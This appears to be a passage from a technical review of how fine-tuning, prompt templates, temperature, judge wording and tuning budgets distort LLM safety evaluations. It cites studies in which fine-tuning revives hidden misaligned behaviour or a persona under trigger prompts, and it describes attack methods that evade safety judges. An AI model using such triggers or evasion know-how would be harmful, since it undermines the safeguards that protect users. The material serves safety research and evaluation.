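Few fine-tuning studies would reveal such effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings because of the cost, and have mostly not tested different learning rates or optimizers. Even the effect of longer training is uncertain. One earlier study found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while another found that harm generally increased with more passes.

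Defenses against accidental damage can also depend on the learning rate. *AsFT* (2025) compares its method, which restricts weight changes in directions likely to reduce safety, with SafeInstr and BEA, which rely on extra safety data. SafeInstr and BEA worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose quickly outside it. AsFT kept harmfulness low over a wider range, and its main setting, the strength of the restriction, worked anywhere between 0.1 and 10.

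## Prompt templates, system prompts and sampling settings

How much safety a model loses when fine-tuned on harmless data also depends on its *prompt template*, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use one template for everybody, which makes the template part of the safety intervention. In an evaluation, the template is part of the measurement, so the result may not hold for people who run the model with a different one.

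### One question in two templates

The table shows the input to Llama 2 when a user asks "What is 12 times 15?", both in a minimal chat template and in one with the safety prompt that Meta recommended.

| Order | Minimal chat template | Template with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens the user's turn | The same marker |
| 2 | Nothing | "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant", then more safety instructions |
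| 3 | What is 12 times 15? | What is 12 times 15? |
| 4 | A marker that closes the user's turn | The same marker |

The answer should be 180 both times. But the model computes its activations from all the text so far, so the safety instructions change the activations for all the text after them. Fine-tuning makes the desired answers more likely given the activations that the training template produces, and this effect may carry over only partly to another template.

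A toy example shows how the prompt template can affect refusals after fine-tuning. Suppose a language model complies with a harmful request with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a score for how inclined it is to comply. Before fine-tuning, z is −6 and the model complies 0.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on math problems, which the model always answers, adds 2 to z under any template and another 2 under the training template only. The model then complies 11.9% of the time under the training template (z = −2) and 1.8% of the time under another (z = −4).

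### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Developers usually fine-tuned and ran a model with the same template. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it when people use the model.

"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning: The Crucial Role of Prompt Templates" describes an experiment that fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on the school math problems in GSM8K with five prompt templates, then tested every version with a safety prompt on two sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 requests. DirectHarm4, which the paper introduced, has 400 from categories in which fine-tuned models comply more often.

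| Template during fine-tuning | Math accuracy | AdvBench attack success | DirectHarm4 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.1% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Chat, with safety prompt | 51.9% | 7.69% | 48.0% |
| Chat, minimal | 51.6% | 2.12% | 19.0% |
| Chat, Alpaca's wording | 50.4% | 0.77% | 19.0% |
| No chat markers, minimal | 49.4% | 0.19% | 5.8% |
| No chat markers, Alpaca's wording | 51.5% | 0.38% | 11.5% |

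The AdvBench rates for the three chat templates represent 40, 11 and 4 successful requests, from one training run each. The DirectHarm4 results are stronger evidence that the method helps, but they also show its limits, since 19% is still four times the rate before fine-tuning. On Llama 2, with three runs per template, the method cut the DirectHarm4 rate from 18.1% to 1.1% and lowered math accuracy by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length by math accuracy, so that choice did not favor the safety results.

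Using different templates for fine-tuning and deployment does not by itself prevent a model from complying with harmful requests. Llama 2 fine-tuned with the minimal chat template complied with 11.0% of DirectHarm4 requests under that template and 20.5% under the Alpaca template. The safety prompt has to be present during use. Without it, the Mistral model fine-tuned with the minimal chat template complied with 60.8% of AdvBench requests.

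Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with a safety prompt but tested it without one. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They included the safety prompt because a model that always fails on a difficult request never produces a refusal to reward. Unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. When they removed a term that kept the weights close to their original values, the rate fell only to 13.8%, so the safety prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

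The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different kinds of training. Lyu and colleagues train on data that erode safety, so they want the damage to stay with the training template. Latif and colleagues want the effect of training to carry over to other templates, because their training teaches safety.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

Damage that appears only under the training template is still in the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method that relies on this dependence on the prompt. Researchers fine-tune a model on bad behavior under a system prompt that asks for it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then remove the prompt. The model rarely shows the behavior by default, but still does under similar system prompts.

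Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts can also bring such behavior back. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, for example by giving dangerous advice. With a system prompt to format answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, 22.3% were misaligned.

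Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. In another experiment, the training data gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never said their name was Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% for some random seeds and 90% for others. A different training prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts revived the persona.

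More training on good data reduces misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Methods that repair a model after harmful fine-tuning can depend on the template too. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that after one such method, SSRD, was applied to Llama 2, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender's template matched the attacker's and 46.3% of the time in one case where it didn't. With the paper's own method, the rate stayed between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the attacker had used, as long as the defender used one recommended template. The method did worse when the defender chose a different one.

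### Removing or swapping the system prompt

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how much chat models rely on their system prompts. They added random noise of various sizes to a model's weights, measured the attack success rate S of each noisy version, and averaged 100 − S, leaving out versions on which every attack succeeded. The resulting score, where higher means safer, describes models with similar weights as well as the original.

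| Model | Its default prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the system prompt lowered every score, by less than 5 points for Llama 2 and by 53 points for the first Mistral model. Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's safety prompt improves safety universally, but two of their scores fell when that prompt replaced the default. A developer can't assume that a safety prompt written for one model suits another, or even the next version of the same model.

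These scores come from a search for refusal phrases in replies to 80 requests, and the template can interfere with that search. When Peng and colleagues used the chat template with the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, the model repeated the safety prompt, and the search counted this as a refusal.

Changing the prompt format can alter the size of an effect without reversing its direction. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines models that became less safe when researchers trained them on another model's outputs. The drop in safety was larger in some formats than in others, but it appeared both with and without the chat template. By contrast, a chat template was enough to change the conclusion about the first TAR checkpoint.

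### Temperature, seeds and repeated runs

A language model gives each possible next word a score zᵢ. The sampling temperature T determines how the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the highest-scoring word. Suppose a reply can start in only two ways, and the word that begins a refusal scores 2 points higher than the word that begins a harmful answer. The model then never complies at T = 0, but complies 5% of the time at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. A test at T = 0 would find no harmful answers, while a user who tries five times at T = 1 has a 47% chance of getting at least one. If the harmful answer has the higher score, raising the temperature makes refusal more likely, so the average effect of temperature depends on the mix of requests.

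*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance with harmful requests for fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B but had no visible effect for fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different random seeds, and tested them on 440 harmful requests.

The seed also mattered. After four passes through Dolly, the five Llama models complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests at a temperature of 0.7, a gap of about 40 requests. The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature. The main finding did not depend on the seed, because every fine-tuned version of both models was clearly more harmful than the original.

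Rankings of similar models are less reliable. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice at temperature zero, with matching recorded settings, and got different rankings. One safety-trained model was 3 points worse than the original in the first test and 5.5 points better in the second. They therefore based their main results on eight sampled replies per request.

Raising the sampling temperature sometimes has little effect on safety. In Latif and colleagues' sweep of one OLMo 3 model, the unsafe rate was broadly stable up to a temperature of 1, then rose moderately before the text became incoherent. Turning on reasoning mode in four Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase could be due to chance.

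An evaluator also has to decide how to count missing answers. On one test, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 64% of harmful requests. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% if only those answers are counted, or 11.7% if missing answers are counted as safe.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge model's prompt can change the measured rate of harmful replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm and gave them all to one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge scored replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Two versions that had the same structure and differed only in wording gave 13.3% and 33.3%.

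The ranking changed mainly in the middle. DeepSeek V3 was reliably the least safe model, and MiniMax M2 was usually the safest. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet under one version (26.6% against 19.4%) but a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

Most of this instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The rate for these 100 requests varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions. For chemical and biological requests, it varied by 4.3 points, which is still large compared with the average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the results can't show which version is most accurate.

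*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that LLM judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that judges that work from a written prompt overrate empty agreement, such as a reply that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops.

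### How a judge can reverse a comparison

Eiras and colleagues found the 24-point effect of style in the HarmBench judge, which missed 12% of harmful replies in their original style and 36% after another model had rewritten them as stories. The share of harmless replies it wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 14%. The test used 100 replies, half of them harmful, and people gave the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals. All four judges did slightly better when the replies were rewritten as bullet points.

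Suppose defense A leaves a model's style alone and has a true attack success rate of 30%. Defense B makes the model write more like a storyteller and has a true rate of 40%. With Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, T·s + F·(1 − s), the HarmBench judge would report 0.88 × 0.3 + 0.22 × 0.7, or 41.8%, for A. For B, it would report 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.14 × 0.6, or 34.0%. The same calculation with Eiras and colleagues' error rates for the other judges gives:

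| Judge | Defense A | Defense B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 40% | A |
| HarmBench | 41.8% | 34.0% | B |
| ShieldGemma | 22.0% | 14.4% | B |
| WildGuard | 37.8% | 38.8% | A, barely |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.2% | 50.0% | A |

An evaluator who knows the judge's true positive rate (T) and false positive rate (F) can recover the true rate as (measured rate − F) / (T − F). But T and F must be measured on the same kind of replies as those being scored. Correcting B's 34.0% with the HarmBench judge's rates for the original style gives 18%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

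Such reversals also occur with real attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful out of many, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for replies wrongly flagged as harmful. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

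### Testing several templates

An evaluator could test a model under several templates and report the worst result. This is better than testing one template, but it can't establish that the model is safe under every template, because nobody can list them all. If a behavior appears under 1% of the templates people might use, a random sample of 20 templates has an 82% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of including at least one template that triggers the behavior requires a sample of 299.

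Testing only a few ways of wording a request can miss a large effect. In Latif and colleagues' test of reworded requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and 91.5% in the most effective of 20 styles. Five styles picked at random would have included that one only a quarter of the time.

Developers who know what the model was trained on can do better than testing a random sample of prompts. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest testing prompts that share a format or a few words with the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to rank candidates by how close their activations are to those from the training prompt. Prompts with closer activations were more likely to bring back suppressed behavior, and this measure predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. The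 evidence covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models. Outside evaluators usually don't have access to the training data, or to the activations if the model is closed.

A company that controls the template can focus on the one it uses, but users can still put similar cues in their own messages. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model's answers to ordinary questions were almost never misaligned, but 7.1% were misaligned when the user's message mentioned preparing materials for a class. With an open model, anyone can also change or remove the template.

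Training a model to behave the same way in every prompt format would reduce the need to search for formats in which it behaves unsafely. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trains reasoning models this way and shows examples in which its model refuses harmful requests with or without the usual template. STAR-1, an earlier safety-trained model, refused the same kind of request with the template but complied without it.

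## Tuning and reporting rules that guard against fragile results

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing settings and reporting results, and these rules would have caught many of the failures described so far. Most of the evidence that they work comes from outside AI safety, because researchers developed most of them for image classifiers, text classifiers and reinforcement learning.

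### A selection rule as part of the method

In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on a kind left out of training, such as sketches. Safety developers face a similar problem, because they can't tune on attacks that nobody has written yet.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that some researchers in this field don't report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. To see how much the rule matters, they compared eight specialized methods with plain training, which minimizes the average error over all training images. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, repeated the whole study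 three times, and trained 45,900 networks.

The table gives accuracy on the unseen kind of image, averaged over seven datasets. IRM, one of the specialized methods, looks for features that predict the label the same way in every domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best specialized method | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images of the training kinds | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
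| Each training kind in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Images of the test kind | 68.9% | 69.4% | 69.2% |

No specialized method beat plain training by more than a point when both were tuned under the same rule. But a paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and plain training on the training domains would report a lead of 2.2 points for IRM. On Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's color and its label changes between domains, IRM led by almost 12 points when both methods were tuned on test data but had no lead when both were tuned on training data, because the training data gave no way to find the settings that worked well for IRM.

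Leaving out one training domain at a time seems closest to the real task, but it gave the worst results. It also takes the most compute, since every combination of settings needs a separate training run for each domain left out. About four-fifths of the accuracy that plain training lost under this rule was lost on Colored MNIST, so the rule may do better where new domains resemble the old ones. In the later version, which covers fourteen methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) again write that nothing beat plain training by more than a point. Their results for this rule show one method, CORAL, 1.8 points ahead, though they found no statistically significant improvement.

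Writing down a selection rule takes almost no effort, and later methods have started to include one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) has its own rule because networks that did well on validation data often did badly on the test domain.

### Equal budgets and the expected best score

Developers can follow a selection rule and still tune their own method for much longer than its rival. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) re-tested optimizers whose inventors had claimed they trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best ones were only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

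The remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget and report how the result depends on it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate the expected best score after n random trials from the trials a developer has already run:

expected best = Σ v · [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of n trials scores exactly v.

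Suppose defense A blocks 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% of attacks in five trials. If two of these results are drawn at random with replacement, the better one is 90% with probability 1 − (4/5)², or 36%, and 70% with probability (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 28%. Weighting all five scores by their probabilities and adding them gives an expected best score of 71.6%.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the formula allows the same trial to come up twice. The paper's correction averages the best score over sets of different trials. Of the ten possible pairs, the best score is 90% in four, 70% in three, 60% in two and 50% in one, which gives an average of 74.0%. The table adds a defense B, whose five trials block 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78%.

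| Trials | A, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

B is the better choice for someone with time for only one or two trials, and A is better for anyone with more. Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover when they ran 50 trials each of two text classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network. The neural network overtook logistic regression in expected score at about 10 trials.

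The calculation uses scores that developers usually throw away, so it needs no new experiments. In a random sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% reported at least some of their best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

The curves are less precise than they look. Tang and colleagues simulated searches with 50 trials and found that 95% intervals calculated by a common method contained the true value for the best of 20 trials only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides exact confidence bands instead.

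Giving each method the same number of trials can also be unfair in other ways. One trial of the neural network took 39 seconds, while one trial of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds. Researchers also have a better idea of where to search for good settings when they know a method well. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

Nor does the curve remove the luck of selection, so developers still need to test the chosen setting on fresh data.

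### Agreement between repeated searches

Cooper and colleagues, who described hyperparameter deception, also proved that a researcher can guard against it. The researcher runs K · R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion from each group. If every group leads to the same conclusion, the researcher accepts it. Otherwise, the researcher concludes nothing.

Their theorem, which guards against the imaginary demon described earlier, assumes that no set of combinations is more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search as under another. The demon then cannot reliably produce both a conclusion and its opposite within an expected time t if

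R ≥ √( t · e^(γK) / K )

With time counted in trials, ten trials per group and a demon that can afford 1,000, the formula requires:

| Permitted difference γ | Groups | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 1,220 |

If all searches use the same distribution, an honest researcher needs a tenth as many trials as the demon can run. At γ = 0.5, the researcher needs more trials than the demon can run, so the guarantee is useless.

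The theorem does not cover searches over ranges that don't overlap, because then no finite γ is large enough. This excludes the comparison of SGD and Adam that motivated the theorem, as well as the earlier example of two teams that sweep different steering strengths. Cooper and colleagues' simpler recommendation for this problem is to widen the range until performance starts to get worse. Many of the unlearning searches by Chew and colleagues would fail this check, since the best learning rate was the highest they tried.

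The guarantee also covers only consistency. All the groups can agree on a false conclusion, for example because they use the same weak attack or biased judge.

Cooper and colleagues tested a relaxed version with 200 trials per optimizer. They drew 11 trials at a time, took a majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 78.8% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD does not outperform Adam. Researchers have to choose how much agreement to require, and they would accept this verdict at 75% but conclude nothing at 80%.

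### The whole curve

Reporting only the best setting hides how narrow the working range is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance over a wide range of hyperparameter values. If performance changes sharply within a narrow region, choosing a fixed version for deployment may be difficult. Each point on the curve needs enough runs to be reliable, so this takes more computation than finding one good value.

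A method can also score higher because it depends more on tuning. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) suggest that this explains some of the apparent improvements from several variants of PPO, a common training algorithm.

A curve for one setting can miss the setting that matters most. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measured how strongly performance depended on each setting. Across 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. Results for 57 control tasks were more mixed. For a method called ACT, the action horizon (how many planned actions it carries out at a time) mattered more than the learning rate on several tasks. Hundia and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of which tokens to read could play the same role in steering.

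For a safety method, the curve should show both safety and usefulness. A developer can summarize it as the share of settings that meet a stated bar for both, such as an attack success rate of at most 15% with at least 95% of harmless questions answered. This share depends on the range of settings tested, so the developer should fix that range in advance. If 6 of 40 settings meet the bar, adding 40 settings with strengths too high to meet it halves the share without changing the method.

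### One test on other data

Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind shows whether a setting did well by luck, but not whether the range of settings that work changes with the kind of data. To find that out, developers have to choose their settings on one kind of data and test them on another, as *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* did with plain and adversarial requests. They should run this test only once, because if they adjust the method after seeing the result, the test data become validation data.

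Information can leak even without such adjustments. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that test data can still influence the choice of search range under Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's procedure, and recommends testing on several domains. The test data may also be less new to the model than they seem. Mayilvahanan (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that training images similar to the test images explain much of the success of CLIP, a model trained on images from the web. A safety tester who uses published jailbreaks runs a similar risk, because the developer may have trained the model on them.

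Some methods have no hyperparameter setting that works everywhere. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses one setting for all environments instead of a new one for each. No step size for DQN worked well in even a majority of the environments. Tuning for each environment separately would have hidden this.

### An outside attacker

A study can follow all of these rules and still use a weak attack. Someone other than the defense's inventors should re-tune the attack after the defense is final. They should report how many attack settings they tried, over what ranges, and how many tries they allowed per prompt. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the defense held because it is strong or because the attack was poorly tuned.

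The evidence for this rule comes from the re-tests described earlier, such as those with AutoAttack and TamperBench. Those results don't separate the effect of an outside tester from that of a larger budget. An outsider may also know less about the defense than its inventors, so they should publish their code and answer questions.

### One defense from start to finish

The following example applies the rules to a hypothetical steering defense. The numbers are made up to illustrate the procedure and don't indicate typical effect sizes.

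Without a defense, a standard attack succeeds on 40% of prompts. The developer tries 40 random combinations of layer and strength on 100 prompts and reports the lowest attack success rate, 4%. With the rival method, a single safety prompt, the attack succeeds on 25%.

Under the developer's new selection rule, a setting must let the model answer at least 95% of 200 harmless questions. With the setting that scored 4%, the model answers only 81%, so the developer rejects that setting. The best remaining setting scores 7%, but it scores 10% on 500 fresh prompts of the same kind because luck had lowered its first score.

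*Equal budgets.* The developer also runs 40 trials of the safety prompt, each with a different wording. The best wording scores 12% on the validation prompts and 14% on the fresh ones, so steering's lead shrinks from 21 points to 4. The developer then calculates the expected best score after five trials, scoring any setting that fails the usefulness bar as if there were no defense. That score is 18% for steering and 14% for the prompt, so the prompt is the better choice for someone who only has time for five trials.

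The developer splits each method's trials into four groups of ten. Steering wins in three groups and the prompt in one. Because the groups disagree, the developer can't say which method is better under the strict version of Cooper and colleagues' rule.

Six of the 40 steering settings reach an attack success rate of 15% or lower and meet the usefulness threshold, compared with 22 of the 40 wordings. Someone who tried five steering settings at random would have a 42% chance of missing all six.

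*Other data and an outside attacker.* The developer freezes both defenses and tests them once on 500 disguised requests from another source. An outside team then tries 40 attack settings against each system on 100 separate prompts, with five tries per prompt, and runs the best settings on the same 500 requests.

| Test | Steering | Safety prompt | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 4% | 25% | 40% |
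| Chosen by the rule, validation prompts | 7% | 12% | 40% |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Disguised requests, tested once | 22% | 24% | 48% |
| Re-tuned attack, five tries | 46% | 50% | 85% |

The original headline result was that steering cuts successful attacks from 40% to 4%, a 90% reduction. The new result is that it cuts them from 85% to 46%, a reduction of nearly half, which is about as well as a carefully worded safety prompt does.

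### Cost

The original sweep for steering took 4,000 replies. The full procedure takes about 94,500, 71% of them for the outside attack. That is feasible for steering, where a trial only requires running the model. For unlearning or tamper resistance, each trial requires training a model, and few academic groups could run thousands of trials.

Developers can still write down the selection rule, count trials and publish all the scores, none of which requires extra runs. A modest search may also be enough, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in the 2021 version of their paper that going beyond 20 trials brought no significant improvement.

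A small budget also limits which conclusions a result supports. Dodge and colleagues note that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving it more trials won't reverse the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the extra tuning might be the reason. Similarly, an attack with a small budget is enough to refute a claim of safety if it succeeds, but its failure is only weak evidence of safety.

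### Methods with many settings

Equal tuning budgets put methods with many settings at a disadvantage, because twenty trials cover one setting well but six poorly. Part of this disadvantage is fair, since anyone who uses the method will also have to tune it.

A method's inventors can reduce the need for tuning by saying which values are likely to work. Teja S and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings, which its inventors should supply, so good defaults count in a method's favor. Across their nine tasks, the most reliable choice was Adam with only the learning rate tuned and the other settings at their defaults, even with large tuning budgets. The inventors of a safety method with six settings could likewise fix five of them, provided they chose those values on models and data other than those used to evaluate the method.

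### One good operating point

A deployed system runs at a single setting. If a company controls the weights, the template and the steering, and has tested its exact setting on fresh prompts against a strong attack, the failure of 34 other settings does not affect the safety of that system today. It also doesn't matter whether the method beats its rivals on average. Requiring the method to work at every strength would rule out useful defenses for no benefit.

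This argument no longer holds when conditions change. The company may fine-tune the model, replace it with a newer version or attract different users, and the old setting is then more likely to fail if only a narrow range of settings works. The company can accept that risk if it monitors the system and re-tunes it in time, as operators do when they recalibrate a detector on deployment traffic.

The argument doesn't apply to a paper that recommends a method for other people's models, because its readers have to find their own operating point. It also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the settings.
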